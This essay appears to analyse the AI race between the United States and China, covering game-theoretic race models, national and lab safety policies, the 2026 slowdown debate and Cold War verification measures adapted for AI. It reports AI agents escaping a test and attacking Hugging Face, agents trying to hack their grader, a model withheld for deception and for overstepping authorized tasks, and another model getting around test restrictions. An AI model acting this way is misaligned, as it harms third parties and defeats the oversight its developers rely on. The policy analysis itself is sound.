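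| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **This country is careful** | 0.145 | 0.239 |
| **This country is hasty** | 0.177 | 0.235 |

A country does clearly better by being careful if its rival is careful, and only very slightly better by hurrying if its rival hurries, so this is a trust dilemma. On these figures, a country should hurry only if it is at least 89% sure that its rival is hurrying. Most of the suspicions described so far would fall well short of that certainty.

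The second fear can make haste worthwhile even against a rival known to be careful. This is so when a safe rival victory counts as a loss of more than about 0.37. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has warned of permanent American subservience, would presumably choose a higher figure. Evidence that Chinese labs were careful would not change the mind of someone who thought this way.

### What the race models add

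A country's chance of winning depends partly on how much safety its rival gives up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a game between teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

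A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 1, a team considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster. A large µ means skill matters much more than risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and e = 1. The weaker team would rather win with almost any level of safety than lose, so it will cut nearly all its safety precautions if that would put it ahead. The leader can stay in front only by lowering its safety level to match its lead in capability. A leader ahead by 0.3 keeps a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Only a leader ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe and still stay in front.

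The formulas in the paper give these disaster risks for two teams.

| µ | e | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The percentages are much too high to serve as forecasts, but the differences between columns are informative. A team that knows nothing about capabilities cannot tell whether cutting corners would help it win. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When both teams know both capabilities, any close race is dangerous. The exception is the last row, where enmity and the reward for skill are lower and full information is safer than private knowledge.

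The assumption that the highest score always wins makes these results more extreme. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their version, a team's chance of winning depends on its lead in score, k₁ − k₂, and on a number m for how decisive a small lead is:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and near certainty when m is 50. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. When m is low, luck plays a large part, so cutting corners gains little even in a close race, and countries that learn they are far apart in capability feel less pressure to do it.

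The historical cases illustrate the theory but don't really test it. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Better information would have slowed that race. Sputnik, by contrast, sped up the space race by showing Americans that the Soviets were slightly ahead in a close contest. The first American satellite followed four months later.

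Emery-Xu and colleagues find that if the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, every country takes less care, because each bears the full burden of its own caution and gets only part of the benefit. This seems closer to reality than a race in which only the winner's technology is dangerous, since Chinese and American labs both release models regardless of who is ahead. A related paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, models when a country that is behind will use a technology it has not made safe. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, one of its results is that a wider gap between rivals lowers the risk if their rivalry is mild and raises it if their rivalry is bitter. American chip controls could therefore widen the gap and make an already hostile China more willing to use AI it has not made safe.

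The danger in these models comes from learning how capable a rival is, so they don't count against giving rivals better information about how careful the other side is. A country deciding whether to hurry needs that information too, and learning that its rival is careful can only weaken the case for hurrying.

### How careful each country is

China has more binding rules on AI than many Americans assume. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to assess their models' security and register them with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The agency had registered 346 services by March 2025. A technical standard issued in 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk and requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions.

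This system shows that Beijing can hold back a product it considers unsafe. But much of the standard concerns political content, discrimination and privacy, and a model that never criticizes the Party could still help someone make a weapon. The rules cover only public services, so a lab can train and use a powerful model internally without registering it.

Chinese regulators have begun to address more extreme AI risks in their guidance. Reuters reports that a safety framework issued in September 2024 under a regulator's guidance did not rule out that AI could obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence. In May 2026 the same regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, which act with much less supervision than chatbots. Under these guidelines, developers should be able to detect, block and recover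 from an agent's improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, although its standards allow developers to hire outside assessors.

Chinese labs have published less about how they would handle dangerous capabilities. More than a dozen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. The following July, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a detailed framework with thresholds for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. But the American evaluation group METR included no Chinese companies among the 12 whose frontier safety policies it compared in December 2025, although Zhipu had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such a policy.

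American government tests give some support to the view that Chinese models are less safe. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Agents based on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI was not a neutral judge, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason. The tests measured how easily someone could misuse a model, which is a poor guide to whether a future AGI would escape its makers' control.

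American companies also differ widely on safety. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety and gave Meta and xAI a D, the same grade as DeepSeek and Zhipu. The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, which probably lowers the scores of Chinese companies. Even so, an American who considers DeepSeek reckless should have similar doubts about Meta and xAI.

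The United States has no general federal law on the safety of frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Opponents of such laws have often invoked fear of China. Abiri recalls that when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, the ban's supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The ban did not become law.

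American companies sometimes hold models back anyway. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. A company that cared only about beating its rivals would probably have released it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

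The worst known incident of the year was also American. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. He says milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around restrictions in a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, so neither country's developers can fully contain their models.

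Each country emphasizes the part of this record that makes the other look worse. Americans point to Chinese models' weak safeguards and published weights, which anyone can modify. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September that powerful American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Chinese developers say open weights are safer because defenders can inspect and adapt them. Hugging Face's experience gives this claim some support. The company used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack after finding the more restricted American models less useful.

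This record suggests that leading Chinese labs take fewer precautions against misuse than the most careful American ones, but nobody can use it to calculate a disaster risk of 25% or any other figure. The Chinese labs' best public models are also three to eight months behind, and a weaker model is usually less dangerous. To justify haste, an American would have to believe that a Chinese lab would stay careless after it caught up, and that the leading American lab was much more careful than the events of July suggest.

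### Policies that allow weaker safeguards

Several American labs have written a version of the argument into their own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, make sure it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

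Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is vaguer and says that the company's use of the measures may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones. In October 2024, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, arguing that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that in that case it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

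Anthropic went further in February 2026. Time magazine reported that the company had dropped a 2023 promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that such a commitment made little sense for one company alone while its competitors were racing ahead.

The argument that a second unsafe model adds little danger is reasonable for misuse, because a terrorist needs only one model that will help and gains little from a second that can do no more. The argument is much weaker for loss of control. If two labs each run an independent 10% risk of losing control of an AI, the chance that at least one of them does is 19%, nearly double the risk from one lab alone.

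None of these clauses mentions China, and another American company could trigger them just as easily. But Chinese open-weight models are an obvious candidate, because users can remove their safeguards. If such a model reaches a dangerous capability a few months after an American one, the American lab may then be free to relax its own safeguards. A lab that underestimated a Chinese company's precautions could also lower its own by mistake, and a Chinese company with a similar policy could then do the same. OpenAI has promised to announce any change, which would at least let outsiders object.

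### The debate over slowing down

In January 2026 Dario Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI. According to Semafor's summary, he believed democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He dismissed the idea of a substantial slowdown, arguing that authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones stopped.

By June his company was less sure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic now wanted the world to be able to slow or even temporarily halt AI development. OpenAI had said the day before that no single company should decide the pace, and that democratic governments had to set the rules.

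*What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and wrote that they were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He added that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If he is right about his colleagues, many people at these labs accept a serious risk of disaster and keep working anyway, as they would if the argument for haste had persuaded them. They may also keep working because they enjoy it or want the money.

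Amodei called for a slowdown four days later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, possibly doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

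He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. "Pacing" meant giving companies time to make their models safe and outsiders time to check, not halting training.

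Amodei was partly answering an argument for racing that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe. According to this argument, slowing down would also slow alignment research, because researchers learn how to align AI mainly by studying powerful models. Amodei thought this was a good objection to slowing down in 2023, when he says studying alignment on the available models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he argued that current models were capable enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

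The American lead is too short for the United States to take that much time alone. If China's best public models are three to eight months behind, a year-long American pause would put the United States behind. Amodei wanted to slow progress rather than pause it, and a slowdown would use up the lead less quickly. His plan still depends on China either slowing down too or falling further behind. This helps explain why he asked Washington, in the same essay, to work with Beijing and to deny it advanced chips, although denying China chips makes cooperation harder.

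In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that the United States build a healthy lead and give up some of it for safety if necessary. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would work, partly because Washington might not choose to give up any of its lead. President Trump's response to Amodei suggests that they had a point. On September 13 he dismissed Amodei's proposal and called those who wanted a slowdown a negative force (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). European governments also ruled out halting AI (Hsiao 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Congress was divided, and Garekar (2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*) thought major legislation was unlikely before a serious accident.

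Trump's argument does not depend on China being reckless. *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (Ingham, 2026) reports that he played down the risks of AI and said that guardrails could be added. In the haste calculation, that amounts to a low value for the danger of America's own AI. If haste raises the disaster risk only from 5% to 6%, it is worthwhile once R exceeds 0.085. In the example, R would be higher than that even if a Chinese victory were perfectly safe, so officials who think like this need no opinion about Chinese safety to favor haste.

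Beijing mostly discussed American motives. Its foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering". Stan reports that the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI", and observes that this treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, argued more thoughtfully that once AI is described as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". A company that warns about AI's power can therefore sound as if it is claiming that power for itself.

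China's own regulators had described AI that might seek power before the charge of fearmongering, and *Qiushi* warned of an intelligence explosion two months after it, so the charge did not mean that Beijing thought AI was safe. Thorbecke argued that China should work with other countries on the threats both sides could at least agree on. An American who took the charge as proof that China did not care about safety would raise their estimate of r for the wrong reason.

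In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggested that legislation cover risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei still opposed a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", although he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Fear of a rival limited how much caution he was willing to ask for, but it had not led him to recommend cutting corners.

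### Whether safety slows a country down

The case for haste depends on cutting corners making a country faster, but the gain in speed may be small. Suppose cutting corners raises a country's chance of winning by only five percentage points, from 50% to 55%, while still raising its disaster risk from 5% to 15%. Haste would then make sense only if R were more than 1.15, which is worse than certain disaster. With these risks, cutting corners must add at least about six points to the chance of winning to make sense at all.

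Abiri, a law professor who teaches in China, argues that the benefits of deregulation are small and short-lived. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and concludes that a country should not give up lasting protection for such a brief advantage. He also argues that clear rules attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because carmakers could sell cleaner cars to customers who wanted them, whereas few customers will pay extra for a model that is less likely to escape from a laboratory.

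Some safety work makes a better product. An agent that attacks its own grader is not doing the job it was given, and businesses will hesitate to trust a deceptive model with their accounts. Amodei says safety also helps Anthropic hire. When new employees chose the company for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He admits that it works best for the leading company, and being ahead also speeds up everyone else. His evidence comes from his own company, which has an obvious interest in the story, and mostly concerns competition for staff within the United States. A Chinese lab may not feel the same pressure.

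Other precautions put the companies that take them at a disadvantage. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model partly because the safeguards on American ones got in the way. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a large part of a lead that may be only three months long, and better engineering cannot recover that time. A country worried about its rival will most easily accept precautions that also improve its products, and will probably want to see the rival wait first.

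## Cold War confidence-building measures and their use for AI

A government that wants its rival to wait needs some way to check that it is waiting. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem with missiles, warships and armies, and over three decades they worked out partial solutions. Diplomats call these confidence-building measures. They make each side's actions easier to interpret without limiting what either side can build. They could help each government understand what its rival was doing at the time, though they rarely settled what the rival ultimately wanted.

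### What the superpowers let each other see

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one long message from the Soviet leader took about 12 hours to reach the White House in readable form. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, which at first used teleprinters rather than telephones. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to explain that American aircraft over the Mediterranean were going to help a damaged US ship, the *Liberty*. The Soviets could probably see the aircraft anyway, but they learned the purpose of the flights from the message.

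The American and Soviet navies harassed each other for much of the 1960s. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 restricted dangerous maneuvers, gave ships a way to communicate their movements, and set up regular consultations, according to Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021). The navies also agreed not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. Once crews stopped doing this for practice, a captain who saw a gun pointed at his ship had much better evidence of a real threat.

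In the missile treaties of the same month, each government promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" of verification or hamper them by deliberate concealment. The phrase covered satellites, radars and listening stations, although neither treaty mentioned satellites. The United States did not publicly admit to having photographic satellites until 1978. The promise protected a kind of spying that both governments had decided to tolerate, but it produced no new information.

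In the Stockholm agreement of 1986, thirty-five countries went further. They agreed to give 42 days' notice of any land exercise in Europe with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite foreign observers to those with more than 17,000 troops. A government that still had doubts could demand an inspection, which the host could not refuse unless it had already accepted three that year. The inspectors could arrive within 36 hours. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in the summer of 1987.

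Under a 1987 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each opened a nuclear risk reduction center, an office that exchanged routine notices over a dedicated link. From 1988 these included at least a day's warning of long-range missile tests, with the launch and impact areas. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's entire territory at short notice, with officers from the host country on board. The cameras could pick out objects about 30 centimeters across, and any member could obtain the pictures. President Eisenhower had proposed a similar arrangement in 1955, but the Soviets rejected it as spying.

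### Able Archer

In November 1983, NATO staff spent several days practicing the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Relations were terrible. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. Soviet intelligence was searching for signs of a surprise attack, and had told its officers in London to watch things like lit windows at the Ministry of Defence and the demand for blood donors. These signs were ambiguous in the same way as chip purchases, since an office can stay lit for many reasons.

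During the exercise, Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany on alert. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence general, noticed the unusual activity and advised against a matching alert. In a 1990 report declassified in 2015, a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States may have put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger".

Some historians doubt that war was close. Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack and that their intelligence services knew NATO's exercises well. Much of the alarming evidence came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain. He said that his colleagues in London did not believe the worrying reports they sent to Moscow, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them. The evidence fits a nervous intelligence service and a limited alert better than a government about to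 launch its missiles.

The Stockholm rules would not have covered Able Archer. It was a headquarters exercise in which staff passed messages and few troops moved, so it fell far below the threshold of 13,000 troops. Similarly, an AI rule that counts chips or computing power might miss a better algorithm, or a lab that uses thousands of copies of a finished model to do research.

### Taking the measures across to AI

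Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for military drones and other self-directed vehicles, modeled on the 1972 naval agreement. Outsiders can see whether a drone keeps its distance even though they cannot inspect its software. An AGI project has very little visible behavior of this kind because most of the work takes place inside computers.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) collects proposals from a workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. They include hotlines, incident reports, published descriptions of models, joint exercises and shared safety tests. None of the named authors worked for a Chinese institution, so the list is a better guide to what Americans would offer than to what Beijing would accept.

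The table tests six possible measures, some from these proposals and some taken directly from the Cold War.

| Measure for AI | What a rival could observe | What a thief could learn | Could a cheat appear to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of very large training runs | Power use and construction that fit the notices, or don't | When a new model is coming and how big it is | Yes, by splitting a run or staying below the threshold |
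| Incident line | The effects of an incident, but rarely its cause | Weaknesses in models and defenses | Yes, by staying silent or calling an attack an accident |
| Visits to data centers | Chips, cabling, power and perhaps usage records | Layout, weak points and possibly training methods | Yes, if it had a secret site |
| Shared evaluation results | Scores, and the model itself if its weights are public | What dangerous things a model can do | Yes, by testing a weaker model |
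| Statement of what a state program is for | Budgets, contracts and staff that match it, or don't | Little | Easily |
| Tolerance of some monitoring | Whatever satellites already show | Little that is new | Only if its program did not show from above |

Notice of training runs would mainly help by making unannounced runs unusual. If ordinary labs always gave notice, finding one that hadn't been announced could raise an analyst's suspicion of a crash program from 5% to about 50%. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a given model needs, so governments would have to keep lowering the threshold for giving notice. Companies would also hate to tell competitors about their next model. They might accept confidential notices between two government offices, like the ones the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987.

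An incident hotline between Washington and Beijing could have mattered in July 2026 if the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test had attacked a Chinese company instead of an American one. A quick call with technical details that helped the victim stop the attack would have been more convincing than a denial alone. The two governments discussed an AI incident channel that year. Shoker and colleagues found no agreement on which failures should count as incidents, or on why a lab would report its own. They also note that the Chinese military declined a call from the US defense secretary in February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

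Visits to data centers would provide stronger evidence. Suppose 80% of governments without a crash program would accept visits, but only 20% of those with one would. An analyst who initially puts the chance of a crash program at 5% should lower it to about 1% if the rival accepts and raise it to about 17% if the rival refuses. But if fear of theft led 60% of governments without a crash program to refuse, a refusal would raise the estimate only to about 7%. Even if the host didn't deceive the visitors, a visit might show that a building held 100,000 chips without revealing what they were computing.

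Published evaluation results let outsiders learn about a model without access to it, but those outsiders have to trust the developer. Shoker and colleagues note that a rival might exaggerate or understate its model's abilities. American and British testers can already run Chinese open-weight models themselves, so Beijing would probably learn more than Washington from an exchange of results. Horowitz and Scharre add that sharing good testing methods could help an adversary build more reliable weapons.

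A statement of purpose is weak evidence, because almost any government would sign a peaceful one, whether or not it was running a crash program. Lawfare points out that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing. A more detailed statement would help, because a rival could compare the details with contracts and budgets. Shoker and colleagues suggest that governments should state which capabilities need special approval and who has to give it.

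The easiest measure to copy is the 1972 promise by the United States and the Soviet Union not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites. The United States and China could agree not to blind each other's satellites, and not to camouflage large data centers or bury them to avoid detection. Monitoring inside company networks would be much harder to tolerate, because a spy who can measure a lab's progress can usually steal its work too.

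### When proof exposes too much

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that countries often fail to reach agreements that would spare them the cost of an arms race because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it threatens the security of the country being watched. An inspector who confirms that a base has no banned missiles may also learn what else is there and where to aim an attack. If one government needs more access than the other can safely give, they can't make a deal, even if both would honor it.

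That gap puts AI in the arms control "dead zone" that Vaynman and Volpe describe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Kreps and colleagues contrast AI with nuclear power. An inspector at a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector examining an AI model might need its algorithms, its training data and details of its use. They therefore think it would be a mistake to create an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

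One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies, whose members would give military AI distinct hardware, watermarks or safety protocols so that outsiders could recognize it. This could make weapons easier to identify, but it would help less with identifying AGI, because the model that worries a rival may begin as an ordinary commercial product.

Katzke and Futerman think the trade-off would be milder for superintelligence, because satellite pictures of a huge data center show only what a rival can already obtain. Governments could protect other secrets by keeping the largest training clusters away from computers that run military AI. Katzke and Futerman also expect governments to accept some exposure to avoid a race.

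This is persuasive for a separate state project in its own buildings, but less so for today's companies, which may use the same chips to train new models and serve customers, including military ones. Karl Mueller, also in Kreps and colleagues, warns that openness can lower a rival's suspicions while making an attack easier. A government that expected sabotage would have good reason to hide the power supply and cooling of its most important data center.

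Arms control negotiators have occasionally found ways to verify one fact without revealing others. Under a 1987 treaty that banned medium-range missiles, American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet factory that made a permitted missile resembling a banned one. They eventually had an X-ray machine that scanned only enough of each missile to tell the two types apart. An AI equivalent would confirm that no model trained on a cluster exceeded an agreed size, without revealing the models themselves. Both governments would have to trust it, even though each suspects the other of tampering with computers.

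### An agreement that gets harder to check

An inspection system that works early in an agreement may become inadequate later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development, which is stricter than a confidence-building measure because it limits what each country can do. In its example, the follower is six months behind the leader. Both freeze their models but keep adding chips, and their total computing power doubles every six months. The later the follower starts cheating, the more computing power it has to close the same gap, and the less time the leader has to notice and respond.

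Let w be that time in months and m the average number of detections per month that the monitoring would produce. The chance of catching the cheat in time is

1 − e^(−mw)

Each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating successfully, and 1.0 if the other side catches it and both race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

mw ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) ≈ 0.38

A shorter window needs more monitoring. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so m cannot exceed about 0.056. With monitoring limited to that level, the agreement needs a window of at least 6.9 months.

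| Months into the pause | Time to respond (months) | Detections needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, the payoff falls below 1.0 and both countries would rather race, although the follower's models are no closer to the leader's than on the first day. If the agreement also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors can verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. If the leader needs two months to restart its own program after a detection, cooperation lasts only 10.9 months.

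Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. They are more useful for showing that a fixed inspection standard goes out of date. Inspectors who find cheating within ten months would be quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year into it.

The example also favors a pause in two ways. First, it requires only enough monitoring that cheating isn't worth the risk, and at that level cheating would still succeed 68% of the time. By the same formula, cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start, more than three times what either country would accept. Second, the model leaves out the security risk that Coe and Vaynman describe. If exposure to spies and saboteurs doubled the burden of monitoring, the pause could never begin.

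Closer rivals have less time. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement at the original cost. In this model, American chip controls would therefore make a pause easier to sustain, but Beijing sees them as containment and might refuse to negotiate because of them.

### Whether such measures come too late

The dates of the Cold War measures support the skeptics. The agreements of 1972 came during détente, those of 1986 and 1987 after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and Open Skies after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Governments agreed to few new measures in the frightening early 1980s. When relations soured again, the United States left Open Skies in 2020 and Russia left in 2021. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* reports that in 2023 Russia suspended its participation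 in the transparency process of New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), drawing on the strategist Colin Gray, doubts that hostile governments will limit weapons they need for their political aims. It also warns that Washington tends to overlook cheating to protect an agreement. Both warnings apply more to limits like Gan's pause than to a hotline, because a country loses little if its rival doesn't answer.

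The hotline is also the best evidence that rivals can agree on such measures before they become friendly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it only eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. Their navies kept meeting under their 1972 agreement after relations worsened. Jane Vaynman argues in a book on arms control that political change inside a country, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements possible because rivals become less certain what to expect. Gorbachev's rise to power fits her argument and suggests that the agreements and the improvement in relations had partly the same cause.

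Evidence from Asia suggests that confidence-building measures can help modestly. Horowitz and Scharre write that border agreements between India and China did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020 but probably reduced the deaths, because both sides mostly avoided using firearms. The United States and China signed agreements on military encounters in 1998 and 2014, but their ships and aircraft continued to have incidents.

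Some Chinese strategists object that transparency favors the stronger side. Shoker and colleagues cite researchers who say the Chinese military considers transparency "disadvantageous" and fears that rules for close encounters would make "increasingly brazen behavior" normal. This account is second-hand, but the logic is sound, since a weaker country may depend on its rival not knowing how weak it is. An honest count of China's AI chips would show Washington how well its export controls were working, and perhaps where smuggled chips had gone.

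American history gives Beijing some reason for suspicion. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) uses the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 treaty on missile defenses to show that governments can seek both advantage and stability in the same agreement. But in February 2020 Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, and cited the 1972 naval agreement as an example.

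In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) notes that the Soviets did not feel ready to discuss limits on nuclear weapons until they had caught up with the United States. He argues that China should negotiate over AI now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American attack. If China instead waits for parity, as the Soviets did, Gan's model suggests that it will become willing to talk just as an agreement becomes hardest to verify.

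## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

China began talks with the United States before reaching parity in AI. Since May 2024, Chinese and American officials have agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, that the two governments will hold a dialogue on AI, and that they will open a communication channel for AI incidents. None of these agreements limits what either country may build. The governments set up the dialogue in September 2026, but as of early December, neither appears to have announced a session since or said that the channel is working.

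### Geneva and Lima

Unofficial talks on AI began before official ones. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had been discussing AI and national security since 2019. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva the year before, and that both governments knew about it. Henry Kissinger, who saw Xi Jinping in Beijing in July 2023, and the political scientist Graham Allison wrote that October that Xi and President Biden should discuss AI when they met. The two presidents did so near San Francisco in November and agreed to official talks. The private meetings may have helped bring about that agreement, but ChatGPT had been out for a year by then and both governments had their own reasons to be interested in AI.

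American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Washington said afterward that it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and wanted the United Nations to lead in governing the technology. Neither government's account mentioned the other's complaint. Officials later spoke of a second round, but none took place before Biden left office.

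The two governments' accounts matched much better in November, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. Both reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had made a similar commitment on its own in 2022, so it gave up nothing by agreeing. China had not made such a statement before, and it did so only four months after suspending nuclear arms talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

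The Lima statement is narrow. It still allows an AI system to detect missile launches on radar, suggest targets, or advise a president who has ten minutes to decide whether to launch. It also doesn't help detect a crash program for AGI, because a country could keep people in charge of its missiles while developing AGI as fast as it liked.

### Who wanted the new talks

Official contact on AI resumed under President Trump, who visited Beijing in May 2026. In Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) quotes him as saying the talks were possible because "we are in the lead".

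By July, Chinese state media and commentators were giving the opposite explanation, that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). They cited the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries. Both explanations flatter the people who offer them and make a deal harder to reach. Americans who think Beijing is negotiating from weakness have little reason to offer anything, and Chinese officials who think Washington is frightened will wait for a better offer.

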